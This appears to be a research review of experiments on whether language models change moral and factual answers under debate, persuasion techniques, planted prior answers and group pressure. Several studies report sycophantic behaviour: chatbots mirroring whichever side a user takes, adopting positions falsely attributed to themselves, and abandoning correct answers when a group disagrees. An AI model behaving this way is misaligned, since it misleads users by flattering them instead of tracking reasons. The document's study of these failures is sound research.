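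These figures don't show how often models changed their moral views in general, because the researchers selected items on which models disagreed and the percentages combine moral dilemmas with safety requests. Geng and colleagues say Claude was hard to persuade partly because it often refused the safety requests and argued that they were harmful. Some of GPT-5's switches may therefore reflect greater caution about a risky request. The researchers also didn't test how often models changed their answers when asked again without a debate, so some switches may be ordinary variation between answers.

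Debate can also weaken a model's stance without persuading it of the other side. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in long discussions, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward a neutral position whichever side they had to defend.

### Do facts persuade models better than norms?

In a second version, only one model tried to persuade the other, using a single technique. It could give information, appeal to the other model's values, tell stories that invite empathy, cite norms (what most people do or expect), or use elite cues (pointing out that respected people hold the view). The researchers measured the percentage of cases in which the other model switched statements, and how many points its agreement rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved away from its original side.

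| Model and measure | Information | Norms | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, switched | 72.7% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5, points moved | 29.4 | 32.7 | 31.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, switched | 27.2% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, points moved | 19.6 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, switched | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, points moved | 18.8 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, switched | 24.4% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
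| GPT-OSS-120B, points moved | 8.6 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

Information led GPT-5 and Claude to switch verdicts more often than norms did, but led DeepSeek to switch less often. The difference for DeepSeek was only six of 180 conversations, so it could easily be chance. Norms and elite cues shifted the ratings of every model except Claude further than information did.

GPT-5's two results can both be right because one measures how often its verdict switches and the other measures how far its ratings move. Suppose information moves seven of ten ratings from 45 to 55, while norms move six of ten from 45 to 65. Information produces more switches, but norms produce the larger average movement (12 points against 7). A researcher would therefore conclude that information persuades GPT-5 best if they reported only switches, but that norms do if they reported only ratings.

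The techniques also don't cleanly separate reasons from popularity. The persuading models wrote their own arguments, and nobody rated the quality of those arguments. A model told to appeal to norms might explain why people accept a norm, which would give a reason as well as report majority opinion.

### Does behavior change along with the verdict?

Geng and colleagues also asked each model what it would do in the situation and had GPT-5-mini judge which side the response favored. In the street artists case, one model approved the performance with noise limits, volunteer marshals and an evening cutoff, and GPT-5-mini counted this as support.

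After debate, the proposed action changed in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude. Claude changed its proposed action more often than its stated verdict, which changed in 24.9% of cases, while the other three models changed their verdicts more often. Stated verdicts mostly changed in the early rounds, but proposed actions kept changing as conversations grew longer. The persuasion technique had no detectable effect on what GPT-5 and Claude proposed to do.

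Geng and colleagues conclude that behavior partly follows stated belief, but the overall percentages can't establish this. GPT-5's two figures add up to less than 100%, so its stated verdict and its proposed action could have changed in entirely different conversations. The action a model describes may also differ from what it would actually do.

A separate experiment on politics measured models' actions in simulated tasks as well as their stated positions. Models read long texts by or about political and historical figures, then completed tasks such as approving or denying applicants at a border checkpoint. Depending on the model, reading the texts changed which side its actions favored in 9.1 to 25.6% of cases and changed its stated positions in 6.7 to 27.2%.

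### Newer models and stubborn ones

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of 13 newer chatbots on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, euthanasia and veganism. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided, and talked with each chatbot for five turns. In one version the user pressed the chatbot for its opinion, and in the other only argued. Another model then judged which side the chatbot's last reply took.

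A chatbot mirrors the user on a topic if it ends up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The table gives the share of topics on which this happened.

| Model | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
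| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

The researchers also took 200 cases where a chatbot had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, and had a new user argue the other side. The chatbot switched in 71.0% of cases when Opus 4.6 played the user, and in about 59% when either of two weaker models did. Some of these switches would probably have happened anyway, since the judge reached the same verdict on only 79.1% of conversations that the researchers ran twice. But noise can't explain the differences between chatbots. Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 switched in only 6 to 27% of cases.

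A model can resist the user without using good judgment. On up to 21.1% of topics, Haiku 4.5 argued against whichever side the user took. Disagreeing regardless of the user's position is no more responsive to reasons than always agreeing.

The debates Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran show another way resistance can mislead. They used dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same initial verdict on 66.1% of the dilemmas, so they debated only the other 33.9%. Claude revised its verdict on 28.2% of all the dilemmas, or about 83% of those debated. GPT-4.1 revised its verdict on 3.1% of all the dilemmas, or about 9% of those debated.

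GPT-4.1 resisted changing its verdict when it had answered before seeing another model's. When the models answered in turn and GPT-4.1 saw another model's verdict first, it tended to follow that verdict. Its resistance in the other debates may therefore reflect a tendency to repeat its earlier answer rather than firm convictions.

### Open to reasons, or easily led?

Some of these results are consistent with a model that responds to reasons. In the ProCon test, answers moved further when more of the arguments favored one side, irrelevant arguments had little effect, and some strong initial views held. But a model that is simply easy to sway could produce the same results, as long as it can recognize which side a text supports and leans somewhat toward its original answer.

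In other results, models seem more easily swayed. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. No user disagreed with the model or took a side. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%.

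Answers on moral subjects were among the least stable. The average rate across models was 80.8% for "moral disputes" and 74.1% for "moral scenarios", compared with 20.9% for elementary mathematics. For most moral arguments, a model has no check comparable to doing the sum in an arithmetic problem.

However, these questions are a poor measure of moral judgment. Many of the "moral disputes" questions are about what a particular philosopher argued, and the "moral scenarios" questions are about what is wrong by ordinary American standards. A model that abandons the correct answer to a "moral scenarios" question has departed from the conventional view, which is not always a mistake.

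Models also change their answers without being given a relevant argument. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding cues such as self-blame, victim framing or a mention of what others think reversed 10.0 to 12.1% of moral verdicts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) got some models to withdraw even basic facts by pressuring them in conversation without offering evidence, though some newer models resisted longer.

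In the political reading experiment, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90.0% of the cases selected for this test, both before and after the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. This suggests that a text's general outlook can change a model's position without a specific argument on the question. However, DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, and relevant passages may have remained because the texts were up to 80,000 words long.

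The mirroring that Nogueira and colleagues found is not conclusive evidence of pliability. A model can't be right to agree with both sides, but a careful listener might also lean toward whichever side they had heard if they heard only one. Unlike that listener, though, models have probably read the standard arguments on both sides during training, since sources such as the ProCon website are public. A model may still be reminded of a consideration by an argument it has already read, but it won't learn a new one.

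Comparing models with people doesn't resolve the question either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Each model played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have persuaded them. The models' agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, so a model that disagreed with them could be judging the arguments better or worse.

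None of these experiments can distinguish between the two explanations, because none compares a strong argument with a weak one for the same conclusion, as the two-by-two test does. They also don't record which conclusions are popular. When a question has a correct answer, researchers could test whether arguments correct a model's wrong answers more often than they change its correct answers to wrong ones. But Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong answers.

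## Do good arguments move models more than bad ones?

Models can usually pick the better of two arguments when the difference in quality is large. It is much less certain that better arguments change their verdicts more. In one experiment, a model trained to argue well judged no better afterwards. Recognizing a good argument, being persuaded by it and judging better as a result are different things. For example, a person can recognize a good argument for vegetarianism and still eat meat, or give up meat because of a bad one.

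### Picking the better of two arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4 billion and 31 billion parameters, could recognize the better of two arguments. They took 15,000 pairs of arguments, each pair on a single topic, from the large collection that crowd-workers had scored from 0 to 1. A wider gap between two scores means the crowd preferred one argument more clearly. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. If it chose the same argument both times, the researchers compared its choice with the crowd's.

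| Measure | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the crowd, gap of 0.25 or less | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement with the crowd, gap above 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Agreement with the crowd, all gaps | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Pairs without a steady preference | 33.5% | 10.7% |

The agreement figures leave out the pairs in the last row, which makes the smaller judge look almost as good as the larger one. The smaller judge consistently chose the crowd's favorite in about 52% of all 15,000 pairs (0.665 × 0.785), and the larger judge did so in about 72% (0.893 × 0.804). The near-chance results on close pairs may not reflect a weakness in the judges, because a different crowd might well have reversed a small gap.

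The judges also named a winner on logic, on rhetoric and on how well each argument helped settle the disagreement. When the smaller judge had a clear overall favorite, that argument also won on rhetoric in 93.7% of pairs and on logic in 82.4%. For the larger judge, the figures were 88.7% for rhetoric and 98.6% for logic. In nearly all the mismatches, the judge had not settled on a winner for that quality, so these figures don't establish that small models reward style and large ones reward substance. The smaller model may just find logic harder to assess.

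On a separate set of arguments, the larger judge's rankings correlated with those of three experts at 0.45 to 0.47, about as closely as the experts' rankings correlated with one another (0.43 to 0.55).

When two arguments on the same topic support opposite sides, the crowd may give a higher score to the one with the more popular conclusion. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only arguments for the same side.

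### Objections to the same position

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) made comparisons of this kind in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. They also wanted longer arguments than the one- or two-sentence ones in the crowd-rated collection.

Their approach assumes that people can often agree on the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it gives no clear answers when the amounts of happiness are infinite. This is a sensible point whether or not utilitarianism is true, but it is nearly irrelevant if the author was defending the theory only for finite cases. Experts therefore rated each critique against the text it attacked, giving scores from 0 to 1 on measures including how central the disputed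 point was, how well the attack succeeded and how good the critique was overall.

One argument is meant to derive a moral obligation from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one scores between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9. It recognized that the premise only describes a belief, but accepted the objection anyway.

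Cooper and colleagues compared models by how they ranked two critiques of the same text. A correct ranking received no penalty, and a wrong one received a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.3 added 0.6. The average penalty was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average was 54% lower than that of random guessing.

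Newer and larger models generally did better, but reasoning at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112 (lower is better).

Since both critiques attack the same position, a preference for popular conclusions can't easily explain these rankings, but style might. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing who wrote each one. The ranking also uses the ratings of a single expert, Emery Cooper.

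Before the test, the researchers worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. The overall results show no sign of this, since the models rank broadly in order of general ability. But an average over every subject could hide a weakness that appears only on the most sensitive ones.

### Conclusions a model already accepts

People tend to judge an invalid argument more leniently when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A model with the same bias would underrate strong arguments for unpopular views. Its judgments would seem to depend on argument quality but would actually follow majority opinion. No study here tests for this bias directly, but several test for something similar.

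In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models often chose a neutral option when answering for themselves, but they usually picked a winner when judging two short arguments for opposite answers, even though they could declare a tie. They also leaned toward particular conclusions, for example advocating vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds.

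This looks like belief bias, but a second copy of the same model wrote both arguments and may have written a better one for the side it favored. A check with GPT-4o also suggests that the text of the arguments mattered. When the researchers replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", the judge gave both very low scores and mostly treated them as equal, whereas a judge that looked only at conclusions would still have preferred one.

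Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating. As evidence, they report that the share of debates without a clear winner stayed about the same when they changed the debaters. But a judge could declare the same number of ties and still choose different winners.

Models may not write their best arguments for the side they favor. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that a model judge rated arguments against the debating model's prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments in line with them. This counts against the idea that the arguments in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* were better on the favored side. But the beliefs were the debating model's, not the judge's, so the finding provides little evidence about how a judge treats conclusions it rejects.

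In *MoReBench* (2025), a large test of moral reasoning, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. A model judge scored their work against detailed checklists, and the groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These scores show that the checklists did not favor one group, but they can't rule out belief bias in the judge. Because the researchers had assigned the first group's conclusions at random, conclusions the judge agreed with should have been about equally common in both groups, and any bias toward them would have cancelled out. Researchers could better test for this bias in the same texts by getting the judge's own verdict on each dilemma, then comparing its scores for reasoning that agreed with that verdict and reasoning that didn't.

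An even simpler test would keep an argument's form and change its subject, for example by replacing eating meat with revenge in the argument from the order of nature. The researcher would ask only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If a model answered yes for eating meat and no for revenge, its answers would depend on the conclusion rather than the logic.

### Do stronger arguments produce larger shifts?

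A model can recognize that one argument is better than another without being swayed more by it. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) examined the direction and strength of arguments. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. Four models rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2, with and without the arguments. An argument moved the rating by an average of 0.48 to 1.44 points, depending on the model and the setup.

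Kaur studied argument strength using the same crowd-rated collection as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. Kaur concludes that the size of the effect correlates with argument strength, but reports neither a correlation coefficient nor separate average shifts for strong and weak arguments. The discussion of the results shows only that answers moved in the direction of the argument, which is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

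Some of the movement had little to do with the arguments' content. An appendix to the preprint by Kaur reports an average rating of −0.31 from a version of Llama before it received any arguments. Arguments in favor raised the average to 0.57, but arguments against also raised it, to 0.07, when they came in the same message as the statement. Opposing arguments lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 0.39 to −0.53, while supporting ones left it almost unchanged at 0.35.

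The models barely moved on a few statements, including that one's own race has many superior qualities and that nobody can feel naturally homosexual. Kaur attributes rigidity on some sensitive subjects to safety training. The rigidity could also be the correct response to bad arguments for false claims, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the ChangeMyView study, Chen and colleagues had models play the original poster. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair challenged the same post, so they argued for roughly the same conclusion, but only one had changed the real poster's view. Few other studies keep the conclusion similar in this way.

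The study's agreement scores, from 0.08 to 0.18, are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%. GPT-5.5, the best model, matched the posters on 58.9% of replies:

(0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

GPT-4o mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, which corresponds to about 54% agreement. Because half the replies had persuaded the poster and half hadn't, kappa also equals the difference between a model's acceptance rates for the two groups. The persuasive replies were therefore more likely to move the models too, but only by 8 to 18 percentage points.

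How often a model accepts arguments is a poor measure of how well it tells good ones from bad. Playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When the researchers asked it to predict, as an outside observer, whether the poster would be persuaded, it accepted 24% and 17%. The model accepted far fewer replies as an observer, but the gap between successful and unsuccessful ones stayed small (9 points as the poster, 6 as an observer).

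### What persuades people and what persuades models

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. People and models differed most clearly on replies that shared fewer words with the original post, not counting common words such as "the". Chen and colleagues found that these replies had higher odds of persuading a person (odds ratio 1.15, where 1 means no effect) but lower odds of persuading a model (0.91). The researchers interpret this as a human preference for fresh perspectives and a model preference for replies that stay close to the original topic.

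Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of novelty, though. A reply that answers the poster's reasoning point by point will reuse more of the poster's words than one that wanders off the subject. The models may prefer replies that share the poster's vocabulary because of shallow word matching, or because those replies address the poster's argument.

Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of the total, persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3%. Models gave somewhat more weight than people to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. Agreement between models and people was about the same on claims of fact, value and policy, so the models were no worse at predicting what would persuade someone about values than about facts.

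The replies that persuaded one Reddit user were not always the better ones, so the gap of 8 to 18 points is not an estimate of the quality effect in the two-by-two test.

### Does learning to argue better improve judgment?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to produce better arguments also reaches better verdicts. They trained the smaller Gemma model on the 156 dilemmas from novels that their solver had confirmed were conflicts between two duties. Each dilemma came in five versions, one for each ethical theory the model had to apply, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, making 780 prompts.

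For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. It then acted as the judge of its own work and compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. From the wins and ties, the researchers estimated a strength s for each answer, using the formula

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν × e^(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 1.5, for example, each wins 40% of the time (1/2.5) and they tie the remaining 20%.

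Training then adjusted each strength for length, so that answers longer than the group's average lost points. The result, r, determined the answer's advantage over the other seven:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − average r of the other seven answers

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Nothing in the process specified which duty should take priority.

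| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and more direct, but not more independent or accurate. In the third test, it read 1,391 conflicts from both parties' points of view and supported each party in turn in more than 40% of them. The framing figures are less certain because the model scored itself. The larger Gemma model found the framing fault in 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% after, so the two judges agree only that the fault became more common.

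The training seems to have taught a style of writing. "Must" and "should" became much more common, and "because" and "although" became rarer. The judge favored words of obligation more than any other feature the researchers measured. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to start from the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's account of events.

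Putting four examples in the prompt, without any training, had a larger effect on some of these measures. When the researchers chose the examples to discourage sycophancy, the model sided with the storyteller in 26.8% of cases. When they chose examples to reduce the order effect, reversals fell to 2.1%. But the examples also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

Training didn't improve the model as a judge either. On pairs where it had a steady preference both before and after training, it agreed with the crowd as often after as before. But the share of pairs without a steady preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

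### Would a larger model do better?

This result refutes the idea that rewarding good arguments automatically improves moral judgment. The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the experiment once, so the method may not always fail. The fall in accuracy on fables has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points, but that interval reflects variation between fables, and another training run could give a different result. Two variants of the experiment produced the same pattern, one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning and one that replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas.

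A larger model might benefit more because it would give itself more accurate rewards. Eight answers by one model to the same prompt are probably close in quality, and on close pairs the small judge matched the crowd barely more often than chance. It also often reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Much of its reward may therefore have been noise, and a steadier judge would reduce that noise.

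But a larger model may not solve the problem. The larger judge was almost as poor on close pairs (57.1%). The researchers had validated both judges on short arguments by people, while the trained model's answers grew to more than 1,000 words. A larger model could also learn to earn high scores from its judge by writing in a confident style. Researchers could train the small model with the larger one as a fixed judge. If the small model's verdicts improved, that would show that poor rewards were the main problem.

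The fable test is also a narrow measure of moral judgment. It counts only one moral as correct for each story, and a model that misreads an old fable might still give sound advice about a friend. The failure to make models side with the storyteller less often is more informative, because supporting both parties to the same conflict can hardly be right.

### Avoiding harm without weighing the reasons

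Larger models also show a gap between acceptable conclusions and good reasoning. For *MoReBench*, 53 people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria concern harmful or illegal advice, while others, labeled "logical process", require a model to explain how conflicting considerations weigh against each other. A language model judged the written reasoning of 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, against the criteria for half of the dilemmas.

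On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm and 47.9% of those for logical process. The paper's text gives averages of 77.5% and 41.5%, but the results for individual models support the higher figures, and the gap is similar either way. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify that relying too much on an AI chess tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their tournament results.

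These results are consistent with models having learned which conclusions are acceptable better than how to reach them. However, part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a model can avoid harmful advice by leaving something out but must write its reasoning down to meet a criterion for logical process. For the commercial models, the judge often saw a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted steps. This could help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 26.9% of the logical criteria while the openly available Qwen3-235B met 65.1%.

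The scores correlated only weakly with tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and user preference (between −0.25 and 0.22). A model's improvement in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that it has become better at weighing moral reasons, at least as measured by what it writes.

A user who supplies an argument also points out the considerations that matter, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 experiment in which models generally outperformed non-experts on standard moral vignettes. But when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. So a model might respond well to a good argument from a user but fail to think of it when judging the case alone.

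Most existing tests can't detect when a good argument has improved a model's judgment. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence. Three quarters compared verdicts with a reference answer, 48% asked for a justification, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. When the reference answer comes from a crowd, a model loses points for following a good argument to an unpopular conclusion.

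## Do models yield to numbers and sources rather than to reasons?

Models yield to claims about who holds a view and how many people share it, even when nobody gives a reason. How much they yield varies widely among models. Some apparent deference to a group may have little to do with the group, because on factual questions simply stating an answer can move a model almost as much.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026) provides the fullest evidence on moral questions. Wang and Koch ran three experiments on 78 dilemmas about subjects such as scarce hospital beds, punishment and privacy. They varied how far a view was from the model's own, who supposedly held it and how many others supported it.

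### Views far from the model's own

In the experiment on distance, eight models first judged each dilemma on the seven-point scale described earlier. The researchers then reminded each model of its answer and showed it one or two sentences arguing for a position on the other side of the scale. For example, a model might answer 5, leaning toward giving the last hospital bed to a parent of three. The researchers would then show it an argument for position 1, four steps away, that a single young adult probably has more years left to live.

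The ranges given earlier apply to six of the eight models, which closed 30 to 50% of the gap when it was one or two steps and 7 to 24% when it was four or more. Qwen-2.5 closed about the same share at both distances (40% and 38%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 closed a larger share when the gap was long (28%) than when it was short (4%).

A model that closes a smaller share of a longer gap can still move about as far. Phi-4 closed 43% of the distance on short gaps, nearly all of which were two steps, so it moved about 0.9 of a step. It closed 20% of the distance on long gaps, which is at least 0.8 of a step. By the same arithmetic, Qwen-3.7-Max moved about as far for distant arguments as for nearby ones and GPT-5.4-mini moved farther, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved less. But a shift of one step does not bring a model to a position four steps away. Arguments that far from Sonnet 4.5's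 view made it less sure of its original answer without persuading it. The probability of that answer changed by an average of 35 percentage points, while the probability of the answer the argument supported rose by only 0.2 points.

Lower quality is unlikely to explain why distant arguments fail. Wang and Koch had Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the position, without telling it the distance. Controlling for these ratings and for length and emotional tone changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%, and the effect became slightly stronger in six of the eight models. This doesn't show that quality is unimportant, because GPT-4o wrote every argument to be persuasive, and the arguments may have differed too little in quality for it to matter.

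Wang and Koch repeated the test on four models with 17 facts that the models already knew, and three of the four showed no significant effect of distance. They infer that the effect is specific to moral judgment. But Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all on the facts, so it could not have shown an effect of distance. It is also unclear what an intermediate position means when a statement is either true or false.

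The distance effect makes dissent harder for a model that shares the majority view. If the model sits at 2 on the scale, a strong argument for 6 might move it only to 3, which is still the conventional verdict. However, Wang and Koch measured distance from the model's own view, not from public opinion, so a model that already held an unpopular view would resist arguments for the popular one in the same way.

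### Whose view is it?

Another experiment tested whether the source of a view matters when no argument comes with it. The researchers took a position that the model had not preferred and presented it in the prompt as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI assistant. The table shows how often that position then became more probable than the model's real answer.

| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
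|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |

No model followed the user more often than it followed an answer attributed to it, so sycophancy can't explain the whole effect. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 80.6% of the time when the prompt mentioned "your" previous answer, but 13.3% of the time when the researchers removed the word "your".

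The last five models in the table look fairly independent, but they responded strongly to a different wording. When the prompt told the model to consider a position and evaluate it carefully, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 84.8% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 53.8%. When the prompt said that some people found the position reasonable, the figures were 7.3% and 5.8%. Telling a model to consider a position doesn't imply that anyone believes it, so the models may have taken the instruction as a hint about the expected answer.

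When a model had adopted the planted answer, the researchers also gave it an argument for its original answer. Seven of the models kept the planted answer in 26 to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. Wang and Koch compare this to how people defend a position they have committed to. But the prompt repeated the false claim about the model's earlier answer alongside the new argument, so the models may simply have accepted that claim again.

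### A single ally

The remaining experiment tested conformity, the tendency to move toward a view because several others seem to hold it. A model gave an initial verdict, read short arguments from three other participants, and then gave a final verdict. The participants were copies of the same model, which the researchers had assigned to support or oppose the initial verdict. The table shows how often the model's probability for its initial verdict ended up below 50%.

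| Model | All three support | One opposes | Two oppose | All three oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |

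Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 abandoned their answers more often as the number of opponents grew. The other five models mostly held out against two opponents but yielded much more often when all three other participants disagreed. GPT-4o, for example, abandoned its answer in 43.2% of discussions without an ally and 2.9% of those with one. The psychologist Solomon Asch found something similar in his conformity experiments of the 1950s, where people yielded far less often when one other member of the group dissented from the majority.

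The figures in the first column can't reflect pressure from opponents, because there were none. Some supporters took a milder or more extreme position on the same side as the model, which may have drawn it away from its exact answer. So only increases above these figures in the other columns suggest an effect of opposition.

These results don't show that models respond to the number of participants who hold a view, because every participant also gave an argument. A model without an ally received three arguments against its view and no new one in its favor, so an ally's argument may have mattered more than its vote. To separate the two, researchers could have one participant make all three opposing arguments, or have three participants state their verdicts without arguing. The effects of distance and argument quality are also hard to separate, since Sonnet 4.5 rated arguments from more distant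 participants as less persuasive.

### Following the group on questions with right answers

Most research on conformity in language models uses questions that have correct answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced an early benchmark, BenchForm, with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about logic and language. A model first answers alone and then sees six other participants' answers.

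When all six participants gave the same wrong answer, five leading models of the time abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The figure rose to 31.3% when the participants had answered earlier questions correctly. It was highest, at 47.2%, when the participants had answered earlier questions wrongly but were now right, so models sometimes gave up a correct answer because an unreliable group agreed with it. This shows that the group's record affected the models' answers, although it isn't conformity.

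A model's own explanation does little to show why it followed the group. When Weng and colleagues asked for explanations, Llama 3 70B's cited the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that unanimous groups misled models at a higher rate than they corrected them. They showed four small open models the answers of six participants, without reasons. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the participants were divided. When all six agreed on the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their mistakes, compared with 32.7% for a divided group.

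The difference between these increases (47 points against 19) exaggerates the asymmetry. In the divided group, three participants already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimous therefore added three votes for the right answer but five for a wrong one. The average also hides large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time in both directions (95.5% and 98.2%), while Gemma 2 9B rarely did (18.4% and 5.0%).

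A related experiment with a different baseline found that wrong answers swayed models about as often as right ones. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six small open models six copies of a line such as "The answer is B", with no speaker named. These lines overturned 66.5% of correct answers when they were wrong and corrected 63.1% of mistakes when they were right. Asking the models to double-check overturned 10.3% of correct answers and corrected 7.6% of mistakes.

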